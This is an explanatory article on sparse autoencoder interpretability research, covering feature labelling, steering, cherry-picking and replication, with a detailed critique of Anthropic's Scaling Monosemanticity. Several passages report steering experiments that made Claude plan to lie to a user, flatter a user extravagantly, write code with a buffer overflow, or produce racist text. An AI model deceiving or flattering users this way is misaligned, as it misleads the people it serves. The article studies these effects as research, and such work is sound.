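# Cherry-picking, selective reporting and replication in sparse autoencoder research

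## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what kinds of claim are made about it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with the unit that switches it on, is a *feature*, and the whole set is a *dictionary*. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Interest grew quickly in 2023, when two research groups reported features in language models that seemed to stand for things a person could name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. One of the groups worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and applied the method to a commercial model in 2024. The largest dictionary from that work has about 34 million features, but a paper has room for only a few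 dozen, so most people know the method through features that somebody selected. Whether their impression is accurate depends on what conclusions a selected feature can support.

### Why not just read the neurons?

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every token each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

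The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied in tiny artificial networks. On this account, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own mixture of neurons. The directions overlap a little, which does limited harm as long as few concepts are present at once. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that if a layer reacts to far more things than it has neurons, the average neuron must react to several.

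A neuron can also respond to several concepts without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two concepts stored at right angles in two neurons and then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both concepts, even though the concepts' directions are still at right angles to each other. Bricken and colleagues also worked through a toy case with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two. Either way, it makes sense to look for better directions than those of the individual neurons.

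### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, give the formulas, which look like this in lighter notation. Let $x$ be the activations at one token and $F$ the number of features. The encoder has a list of weights $e_i$ and an offset $a_i$ for each feature, and from them it computes $f_i$, the strength at which the feature fires:

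$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + a_i)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its feature's strength, and a fixed offset $b$:

$$\hat{x} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F + b$$

Training adjusts the weights, directions and offsets to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens (the bars stand for the length of a vector):

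$$L = |x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \left( f_1 |d_1| + f_2 |d_2| + \dots + f_F |d_F| \right)$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features fire at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. In all three of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 features fired on the average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, with the rest left as error.

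A small example adapted from Shi and colleagues shows the arithmetic. Each activation consists of two numbers, and there are three concepts whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We assume that training has found exactly these directions for both the encoder and the decoder, that all offsets are zero, and that $\lambda$ is 0.1.

| Concepts present | Activations | Feature strengths | Reconstruction | Loss |
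|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 |
| First at 2, second at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90 |
| All three, at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the top row, the raw scores are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU removes the two negatives, so recovery is perfect. In the middle row, the second concept is present, but its overlap with the first reduces its score to exactly zero, so its feature does not activate. In the bottom row, three concepts are present and the autoencoder detects none of them, yet the loss is as low as possible. Real activations have many more dimensions, so directions can be nearly perpendicular and interfere less with each other. But the loss does not measure whether features are meaningful, and it does not take the model's output into account. Researchers hope that training will produce features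 that make sense to people, but they have to check this separately.

Many papers use "feature" both for a concept that the network itself stores and for a unit of the autoencoder. Part of the dispute is whether the two match, so "feature" here means only the unit.

### How a feature gets its label

The features in a trained dictionary have no labels. To label one, researchers run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. A language model reads those passages and writes a short description, the label. A language model then uses the label to predict where the feature fires in new text, and the automated interpretability score measures how well it does. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, the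 language model estimates how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true values. In detection, it only has to identify the passages where the feature fires. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in each passage are the ones on which the feature fires.

A good label can still be right in two quite different senses. *Specificity* is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. *Sensitivity* is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. (Statisticians would call the first of these precision, and they use "specificity" for something else, namely how often a test stays silent when it should.)

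Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature is quite specific to Arabic script but less sensitive to it. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where it is strongly active, so a label based on the strongest passages describes the feature where it is most specific. The feature misses the common Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead.

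The top passages are evidence only of a feature's specificity, since a list of texts on which it fired cannot include the ones it missed. Templeton and colleagues reported that they had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts that resembled a feature's own examples, then counted how often the feature fired on them. They tested a dictionary of a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with interpretability scores of 0.9 or more, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor generated texts do not seem to explain this, because human raters found 79 percent of the texts that had failed to trigger their feature indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of further real examples.

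That paper's abstract refers to "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity, but the 82 such features make up 6 percent of the group. This was also an easy group, because the filters had already removed about four in five of the 10,000 sampled features, including rare ones and ones that did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The result shows that a feature can have both a high score and poor sensitivity, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

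### Steering

A label describes what sets a feature off. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function in the model, which is why they also used *steering*: changing a feature's value while the model runs, to see whether the output changes as the label suggests. They split the activations into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, fix one feature at a chosen value $c$ inside the reconstruction, leave the error alone and let the later layers run on the result. Written out, the new activations are

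$$x' = x + (c - f_i)\, d_i$$

They state $c$ as a multiple of the highest value the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data, and call that multiple the *steering coefficient*. When they set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum, Claude's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Other papers scale the coefficient differently, so a coefficient of 5 may not mean the same thing in two papers.

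In the toy dictionary above, fixing the second feature at 4 when the activations are (2, 0) changes them to (0, 3.46). Running the encoder on the result gives 3 for the second feature and 0 for the first, so the intervention has added one concept and removed another. Features overlap less in a real model, but the interventions are large. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting effects usually required values outside the range the feature reaches on its own. They typically used coefficients between −10 and 10, and at extremes such as 100 the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

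### Four claims about one feature

Suppose a team trains a dictionary of 10,000 features and comes across one that fires on chess openings. (The team and the feature are invented.) Their paper could go on to claim any of the following:

1. This dictionary contains a feature for chess openings.
2. Most features in this dictionary are as easy to interpret as this one.
3. This feature causes the model to write about chess openings.
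4. Steering with this feature works better than simpler ways of getting the model to write about chess openings.

These are claims of existence, prevalence, cause and comparison. Shi and colleagues have a finer scale for some of these claims, with six levels from "the activations carry some information about the concept" to "the account predicts behaviour it was not fitted to". Their scale measures how well a feature is understood, but not how many others are like it or whether another tool would do as well.

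One good example is enough to show that interpretable features exist, so hand-picking it is not a defect. Bricken and colleagues checked whether their feature was specific and sensitive, had sensible effects on the output, differed from any single neuron, and resembled a feature in a second model. They called the exercise an existence proof. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their first four examples, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, were meant to show only that interpretable features exist.

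A claim about what share of features are interpretable requires a random sample, but the sample can be small. If 60 of 100 randomly drawn features turn out to be interpretable, the true share is probably within ten percentage points of 60 percent, whether the dictionary holds ten thousand features or 34 million. The claim must also state clearly which features the sample was drawn from. About 65 percent of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary never fired on a test run of ten million tokens, so "most features" only makes sense as a claim about the features that did fire.

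The invented team shows how easily readers can confuse the two claims. Suppose the team drew forty features at random, found the chess feature among them and wrote "our dictionary contains an interpretable feature for chess openings". A newsletter reports that the method breaks a model down into interpretable features. Nobody has lied, but a reader of the newsletter now believes something about the other 9,999 features. If 60 percent of the dictionary is as clear as the chess feature, forty random draws are almost certain to include at least one clear feature. If only 5 percent is, the chance is still $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87 percent. The example therefore hardly helps to tell the two dictionaries apart. Reporting the count would have distinguished them, because the team would expect about 24 clear features out of forty in the first dictionary and about 2 in the second.

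A causal claim needs an intervention with controls. These should at least include an equally strong push along a random direction or an unrelated feature, to test whether any push would have produced the same effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which a push along the supposedly correct direction changed the behaviour as expected, but so did a push at right angles to it. Even a well-controlled effect supports a narrower claim than it seems to. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Position*, give the example of a model that refuses requests. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

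A feature's effect when strongly amplified can also differ from its effect in normal use. Templeton and colleagues found that the model produced racist text when they set a feature for hateful language to twenty times its maximum activation, but they add that this doesn't mean the model would do so in normal use. To learn what a feature normally does, researchers have to switch it off where it fires naturally. When Bricken and colleagues did this with the Arabic feature, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse.

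Lin and Liu go further and argue that a causal claim about a feature rests on assumptions that researchers seldom state, such as the assumption that the autoencoder has found the model's own concepts rather than an arbitrary recombination of them. The argument seems logically sound, but their evidence about what researchers do in practice is thinner. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, but they chose the papers by hand, only one person did the coding, and they say they are not estimating how common the problem is. A follow-up on thirty papers used only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has such a section.

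A comparative claim needs a baseline, meaning a simpler or older method tested on the same task with the same data and comparable tuning effort. The tasks must also be chosen without regard to which method does well on them, a condition that is easy to break. Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with a simple steering vector, which they computed by subtracting the average activations on a few negative examples from the average on a few positive ones. The simple vector did about as well in two of seven cases, and only the feature worked in the other five. But they had selected all seven because feature steering succeeded there, so the simple vector could at best roughly tie. They described the comparison as qualitative and left a rigorous one to future work.

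### Choosing, reporting and repeating

*Cherry-picking* is choosing cases for display because they suit the point. It can be done openly. Bricken and colleagues say that their detailed examples are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and they published browsable pages for every feature in 90 dictionaries so that anyone could look at the rest. *Selective reporting* is publishing only some of the results, chosen by how they came out, without saying how many there were. The chess team can fairly publish its best feature if it also reports the total of forty, because readers need that number to take the selection into account.

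Selection can also happen without anyone discarding a result. *Researcher degrees of freedom* are the choices still open while the results are coming in, such as which layer, dictionary size, prompt and steering coefficient to use, which of several similar features to study, and what counts as success. Each choice may be sensible, but three layers, five candidate features, six coefficients and ten prompts make 900 possible outputs, of which a demonstration shows one. One way to fix these choices is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before the results are known.

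*Reproduction* is rerunning the original code on the original data, which catches mistakes. *Replication* is testing the claim again with new data, a new model or new code, which shows whether it holds elsewhere. Outsiders cannot reproduce the Claude 3 Sonnet results because the model is proprietary. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) therefore used Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, and open-source autoencoders to test Anthropic's claims that autoencoders yield interpretable features and that these features can steer a model. They use "reproduce" and "replicate" more or less interchangeably, but their study is a replication by the definitions above. They state their assumption that different models trained on similar tasks and data end up with similar features. If a steering effect fails to appear in Llama, the cause may be a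 problem with Anthropic's claim, the open-source autoencoder or that assumption, and the failure alone cannot show which.

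## What can a hand-picked feature show about the rest?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature and most other well-known showcase features come from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's May 2024 paper. Templeton and colleagues had far too many features to inspect, so they searched their three dictionaries for interesting ones and showed what they found. They also ran a few checks that did not depend on anyone's choice of feature. Those checks are a reader's main evidence about the millions of features that were not shown.

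### What Anthropic showed and how it chose

"Scaling Monosemanticity" starts with four simple features, which fire on the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (the label has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the label fits exactly). Ratings were high where a feature fired strongly and lower where it fired weakly. The bridge feature, for example, seems to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues say they picked these four for their "straightforward interpretations", because the automated ratings are more reliable for such features. They also say they don't mean the four to represent the dictionaries as a whole.

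The team found one of the more abstract features by giving Claude a short Python function with a variable misspelt as "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously from the typo onward, so they tested what else it responded to. It fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them. They chose this feature because it looked interesting, but any of the later tests could have contradicted their guess, so those tests are better evidence than the first impression.

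The third group contains features that might matter for safety, such as those for security flaws, hate speech, flattery, deception and biological weapons. To find them, the team mostly wrote prompts about a topic and looked at which features fired most strongly, often adding prompts on other topics to filter out features that fire on everything. An appendix lists about 90 more such features. Templeton and colleagues warn that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", and that finding such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

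The labels could also have been worded differently. In the main text, one feature is labelled "Treacherous turns", an AI safety term for a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. In the appendix, where Claude wrote most of the labels, the same feature is described as people revealing their true goals after a triggering event. Its top texts include complaints about companies that change the deal after an acquisition. Another feature is described as "developing" biological weapons in the main text and as discussion of the threat from them in the appendix. Both sets of labels fit the displayed texts reasonably well, but those in the main text sound more alarming.

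Templeton and colleagues call one of their own examples "somewhat cherry-picked". They had asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features with the largest effect on the answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which together look like a chain of reasoning. But the result depended on which wrong answer they used for comparison, and for some other prompts they found only features related to the input or the output. They don't say how many prompts they tried.

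### Checks that did not depend on the choice

The team inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand. The neurons seemed much harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. To quantify the difference, the team then ran the automated interpretability test on 100 random features and 100 random neurons. The features scored significantly higher on average, and they also did better on the 0-to-3 scale.

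Templeton and colleagues report that features score higher than neurons on average. This is good evidence that the average feature is clearer than the average neuron, but weaker evidence about how many features are clear. In an invented example, every neuron scores 0.2, 40 of 100 features score 0.8, and the other 60 score 0.2. The features' average is then 0.44, more than twice that of the neurons, although most features are no clearer than a neuron. Templeton and colleagues do not set a score above which a feature counts as interpretable, so they do not report what share of features are interpretable.

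A random sample also has to be drawn from a population. The number of features in a dictionary overstates the size of that population because some features are dead, meaning they never fired in the ten-million-token test run.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

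The largest dictionary is eight times the size of the middle one but has only about four times as many live features. Some "dead" features may be rare rather than dead. A feature for something that appears once in 20 million tokens would be missing from a sample of 10 million tokens about 60 percent of the time. Even so, the headline figure of 34 million overstates how many features the team had to choose from.

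The coverage test worked in the opposite direction, from a list of concepts to matching features. For each concept, the team gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Claude label them. A human rater then judged whether any label was specific to that concept. Claude could name all the London boroughs when asked, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. This result is much harder to inflate by selection, because the boroughs were on the list before anyone knew which ones had a feature.

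Frequency explains most of the gaps. Chemical elements that appear often in the training text nearly always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. To have the same chance of containing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live features.

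A dictionary can capture a concept without having a feature dedicated to it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But examining the existing features gives no hint of which are missing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who leads this line of research, made a rough estimate of how many are missing. The dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about individual coffee shops and street corners, and there must be at least a hundred of these per neighbourhood. He inferred that there are at least a hundred times as many features still to find.

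### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose the worst about the largest dictionary, namely that its directions mean nothing. Suppose also that one live feature in 100,000 happens, by pure luck, to have top texts that all fit a single theme. The number of perfect-looking features is then

$$12{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 120$$

If one in 100,000 of the 12 million live features were clear, there would be 120 clear features, more than enough to fill the appendix. That rate is only an assumption, but even one in a million would give 12, three times as many as the paper opens with. If 70 percent were clear, there would be 8.4 million. A gallery of 90 good examples would look the same whether the rate was one in 100,000 or 70 percent.

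Luck is nevertheless a poor explanation for the features that Templeton and colleagues showed, partly because they usually named the concept before they looked for the feature. If 120 lucky features fell at random among 10,000 equally likely themes, the expected number for the Golden Gate Bridge would be about 0.01. Finding a clean feature for a concept named in advance is therefore much better evidence than browsing until a theme appears. The advantage shrinks with every concept tried, since a hundred searches would raise the expected number of lucky finds to about one. Outside the coverage test, the paper does not report how many searches failed.

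The bridge feature also passed tests unrelated to how the team found it. It fired on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. It was also the most active feature on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge, in several languages. If a meaningless feature had a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing such a test, only about one of the 120 lucky ones would pass. So the feature almost certainly does respond to the bridge and things like it. These tests don't help to estimate how many other features are as good.

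For that, a random sample works much better than a gallery. Say a team draws $n = 100$ live features at random and judges 70 of them clear, so that $p = 0.7$. A standard 95 percent range for the true share, with $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

which comes to about 60 to 78 percent. With 35 clear features out of 50, the range widens to about 56 to 81 percent. Even the low end of the first range would mean more than seven million clear features in the largest dictionary, which no number of showcase examples could establish. Templeton and colleagues had random samples of both these sizes. Had they also published a count of clear features, with a definition of "clear", readers could have worked out such a range for themselves.

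Researchers were joking about the problem before the paper came out. On 1 April 2024, a parody on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, presented a set of remarkably interesting features as a random sample. One fired on events that *The Simpsons* had predicted. Another fired on criticism of effective altruism, a third on criticism of that criticism, and a fourth on criticism of that in turn. A feature that seemed to be for DNA turned out, on closer inspection, to be for rat DNA, and then for the DNA of Japanese rats. The parody's authors clearly expected readers to recognise the habit, though a joke cannot show how often researchers fooled themselves in this way.

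### The charge of cherry-picking

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper reviewed the paper on a forum the day Anthropic published it. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) praised the experiments as brilliant and useful for science, but wrote that the work still consisted of "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". (In a streetlight demo, researchers choose tasks that suit their method.) He thought it had not yet shown that sparse autoencoders help with practical safety tasks or do better than existing tools. He also suspected that the research served Anthropic's image more than safety, though nothing in the paper could settle that question about motives.

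Part of Casper's complaint was about wording. The first key result that Templeton and colleagues list is "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." This could mean that some of the features are interpretable or that the features generally are. Casper accused the paper of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. In the abstract of a version dated May 2026, Templeton and colleagues make the modest claim, that the autoencoders "can extract" interpretable features. They also concede there that the set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features capture what the model computes, but the original sentence is still in the list of key results.

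Several readers defended the paper in the comments. One argued that scaling was an important result in itself, because people could reasonably have expected the method to work better or worse on a large model. The same reader noted that outsiders could run some of the missing experiments, but not the scaling experiment, and that eye-catching results help build excitement for the field. Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher, took a similar view in a comment on a separate review, Burget (2024), *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*. He thought the paper's point "was basically scale", and that it was unproductive to criticise it for failing to prove the method useful if it hadn't set out to do so.

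The argument from excitement seems the weakest of these. Another commenter replied that people already overrated Anthropic's interpretability work, and that this is bad for a field that hopes to detect subtle and dangerous failures. The argument from scale is stronger. Before this paper, the best-known result came from a model with a single layer, and nobody knew whether the method would produce anything readable in a commercial model. A few good features are enough to answer that question, even if they are hand-picked.

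The commenters also disagreed about who was to blame for exaggerations elsewhere. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK parliament in a letter that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Casper thought that how Anthropic presented its work had contributed to such claims. Others answered that Anthropic had always been clear that interpretability was far from solved, and that the error was the firm's. Casper accepted most of this, but said that broad sentences like the one about interpretable features still make such misunderstandings more likely. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cannot have prompted the letter, since Casper was already discussing the letter on the day the paper appeared. The letter shows that some people overestimated the field's progress, but not that showcase features caused them to.

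Of the four kinds of claim about features, existence claims are not weakened by the charge of cherry-picking, because hand-picked examples are the right evidence for them. The charge is partly fair for claims about prevalence. The team drew random samples and said that the first four features were not typical, but the samples support a comparison with neurons, which is a narrower claim than the one in the key results. The steering examples raise a similar question about causal claims, because readers mostly see the prompts and settings that worked.

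The charge is strongest where it concerns the lack of comparison with other methods, although cherry-picking is not quite the right word for that. When a commenter asked whether the steering examples didn't count as a practical task, Casper replied that a proper test would fix a list of edits in advance and compare the features with other ways of making those edits. A random sample of features would not have met that objection. Templeton and colleagues had left rigorous comparisons to future work, so the two sides largely agree on the facts here but disagree about whether a paper that Anthropic presented as progress on safety should have included such a test.

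### How the strongest examples mislead

Casper also complained that the paper did not mention earlier research on how a unit's top examples can mislead researchers even when nobody has cherry-picked. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Researchers who each used only one of these datasets would have confidently given the same neuron different labels.

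To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing whether a group was a top ten or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 groups from neurons (80 percent), but in only 4 of 29 random groups (14 percent), so they were not just imagining patterns. But both also found one in 27 of 33 groups (82 percent) from random directions, which nobody would expect to represent anything. The samples were small, and 80 percent of 25 groups is compatible with a true rate between about 60 and 90 percent, so random directions may really show patterns somewhat less often than neurons. They still showed them far too often for a clear pattern in the top ten to prove that a direction represents something. Neurons also had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets.

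The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. In any direction, the sentences furthest along it within one dataset will tend to be close to each other and therefore have something in common. The pattern they share is real, but it may be specific to that part of the dataset and be poor evidence of what the neuron does elsewhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

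How far this applies to sparse autoencoders is less clear. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons and one vector per sentence, whereas a feature is inactive on most tokens, and its inactivity is informative too. Templeton and colleagues also took some precautions. They rated weak activations as well as strong ones, drew their displayed texts from two large and varied collections, and tested some features on images and other languages. They acknowledge that neither the training data nor the displayed texts included conversations between a user and Claude, which is how people use the model. Casper was therefore probably right that their method is prone to the illusion, but it is probably less prone than the study of BERT alone would suggest.

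Features look less clear at weaker activations than in their top texts. From the rating plots, Burget concluded that features can be trusted only above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the activation scale, and that few activations are that strong. He also doubted that the "Rwanda" feature was about Rwanda, since he couldn't see it fire on the word. Templeton and colleagues respond to worries about weak activations by arguing that the strongest ones affect the model most. But features can also fire weakly on text that fits the label perfectly. One of the commenters on Casper's review found a passage about machines programmed to destroy all other technology that barely activated a feature for dangerous AI. The commenter admitted cherry-picking the passage, and Burget likewise reported the oddities that caught his eye in the displayed features. Like showcase features, these observations show only that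 such cases exist.

Sensitivity, or how often a feature fires when its concept is present, needs a more systematic test. Two months after the paper, Anthropic published a first attempt for the four opening features, which it asked readers to treat as an informal lab-meeting report. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 short snippets of text, and the team checked whether the feature fired on the relevant ones. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to give a result. The other three features were "not perfectly described" by the labels in the paper, even though they had been chosen for being easy to interpret. There was also some evidence that several features share a broad topic between them.

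The later test by Tian and colleagues uses newly written texts and works for thousands of features. For each feature, a language model gets 15 texts on which the feature fires and writes ten more. The 15 are the ten on which it fires most strongly and five sampled from the rest, with a preference for stronger ones. The model never gets a label, so a bad label can't cause a low score. Most of the 2,061 features they analysed in one dictionary scored well.

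With only ten texts per feature, some features are bound to score low by chance. If every one of the 1,347 highly interpretable features had a true sensitivity of 0.85, and the ten texts were independent, about 13 would score 0.5 or less. The actual number was 82, so chance explains only a small part of it. Eight of the 82 never fired on the new texts, although Tian and colleagues suspect that three of these failed because the generated texts put the key phrase at the very beginning. Interpretability and sensitivity were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.24, so a clear label is a poor guide to whether a feature fires on most of what the label describes. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it fires on only some of them, studying it reveals only how the model handles those.

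Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 in the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire and when they changed their filtering rule. The averages depend heavily on that rule, which drops features that fail to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. In a separate set of 112 smaller dictionaries, average sensitivity was 0.83 before this filter and 0.98 after it, though some of the difference is probably an artefact of shortening the texts. If the decline continues in larger dictionaries, features from Anthropic's 34-million-feature dictionary would miss more instances of their concepts than features from its two smaller ones. Results from a different model and a dictionary one thirtieth the size are not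 enough to infer this safely, and the top texts in Anthropic's paper cannot be used to check it.

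## How many steering attempts lie behind a published demonstration?

A steering demonstration usually shows one prompt with two answers, one from the ordinary model and one from the steered model. Readers can't see how many other prompts and settings the researchers tried first. If they tried many, a good example may be partly due to luck, and even a real effect may be much less reliable than it looks.

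### The choices behind one example

A published example depends on the choice of feature, layer, coefficient and prompt, and on what counts as a success. It also depends on the seed (the number that initializes the random number generator), because language models pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

Even a single concept often has more than one reasonable feature to steer. Templeton and colleagues list the five features that fire most strongly on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One responds to the bridge itself, another to the word "bridge" in several languages, and another to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A researcher who wanted the model to talk about the bridge could have tried any of them. The team trained all three of its dictionaries on the middle layer, so it had no choice of layer, but people who use public dictionaries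 can often pick from several.

Suppose a team tests a feature that has no useful effect at all. It tries five coefficients on six prompts, which makes 30 combinations, and each output has a 2 percent chance of looking right by accident. If the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one good-looking output is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

So about 45 percent of useless features would yield an output good enough to publish, and a team that tried ten of them would have a 99.8 percent chance of finding at least one. This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent, but neighbouring coefficients tend to give similar outputs on the same prompt. If the 30 outputs amounted to only ten independent tries, the 45 percent would drop to 18 percent.

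Reporting the number of successes would solve most of the problem. In 30 attempts, a useless feature would succeed 0.6 times on average, and at least three times only about 2 percent of the time, so three successes are decent evidence of an effect. But a reader who sees only one printed example can't tell that 27 of the attempts failed.

The 2 percent is invented, and the real rate depends on how specifically success is defined. An answer could easily become "more philosophical" by chance. But when Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge, which would hardly ever happen by chance. If the accidental rate were one in 10,000, only 0.3 percent of useless features would produce such an answer in thirty tries. For a demonstration like this, the number of attempts hardly matters for judging whether the effect is real, but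 readers still need it to know how often the effect occurs.

### What Anthropic reported about its examples

The printed examples from Claude 3 Sonnet use different coefficients. At a coefficient of 5, a feature for unsafe code made Claude write a program with a buffer overflow (a bug that lets data spill past the memory reserved for it), one for flattery made it praise a user extravagantly, and one for secrecy made it plan to lie to the user. The bridge example uses 10, and another uses 2.

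Templeton and colleagues say that the strength needed for an interesting effect varies by feature, which suggests that they set each coefficient by looking at the outputs. They describe doing so for the simple steering vectors that they compared with features. They raised the strength if nothing changed and lowered it if the output became nonsense. This tuning is reasonable, since nobody knows the right strength in advance, but each adjustment is another chance for an accidental success.

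The most fragile example involves the code error feature. When the team strongly raised it on correct code, Claude predicted an error message that the code would not have produced. When they strongly lowered it on faulty code, Claude predicted the output of the bug-free code. When they also added the marker that Python shows at the start of a new line, Claude rewrote the code without the bug. They call this last result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt, but argue that it would not happen at all without a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs. That is plausible, and the two simpler results support it. But language models often correct bugs without steering, so counting how often Claude rewrote the code with and without steering, over many versions of the prompt, would have given much better evidence than one success.

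In another example, the choice of feature depended on the choice of prompt. The team asked Claude to forget a word. Claude can't do this, but it normally claims that it has. The team looked at which features were active just before the answer, found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, and set it to twice its maximum. Claude then revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Because the team found the feature on the same prompt they used for the demonstration, we can't tell from this example whether the feature makes Claude more honest elsewhere. A feature for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer. If two features work, perhaps many others would too, and so might steering by the same amount in a random direction.

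Templeton and colleagues do not say how many attempts lie behind any of these examples. Their methods appendix explains how they changed the activations and which range of coefficients they typically tried, but neither it nor the main text gives the number of features or prompts they tried, or how many attempts failed. According to the list of contributions, one author built an interface for steering and another made it faster, so attempts probably took little effort. Their comparison with simple vectors used only successful cases, which suggests that some cases were unsuccessful.

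In their defence, they had labelled the features from texts before steering with them, and they mostly steered on prompts where the feature was inactive. The outputs therefore had to match an existing label, which makes accidental successes rarer. They also say that their aim was to establish that features have the expected causal effects, not to improve steering. The examples serve that aim fairly well, but they are poor evidence of how often a clearly labelled feature will steer the model as expected.

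### Looking at a range of coefficients

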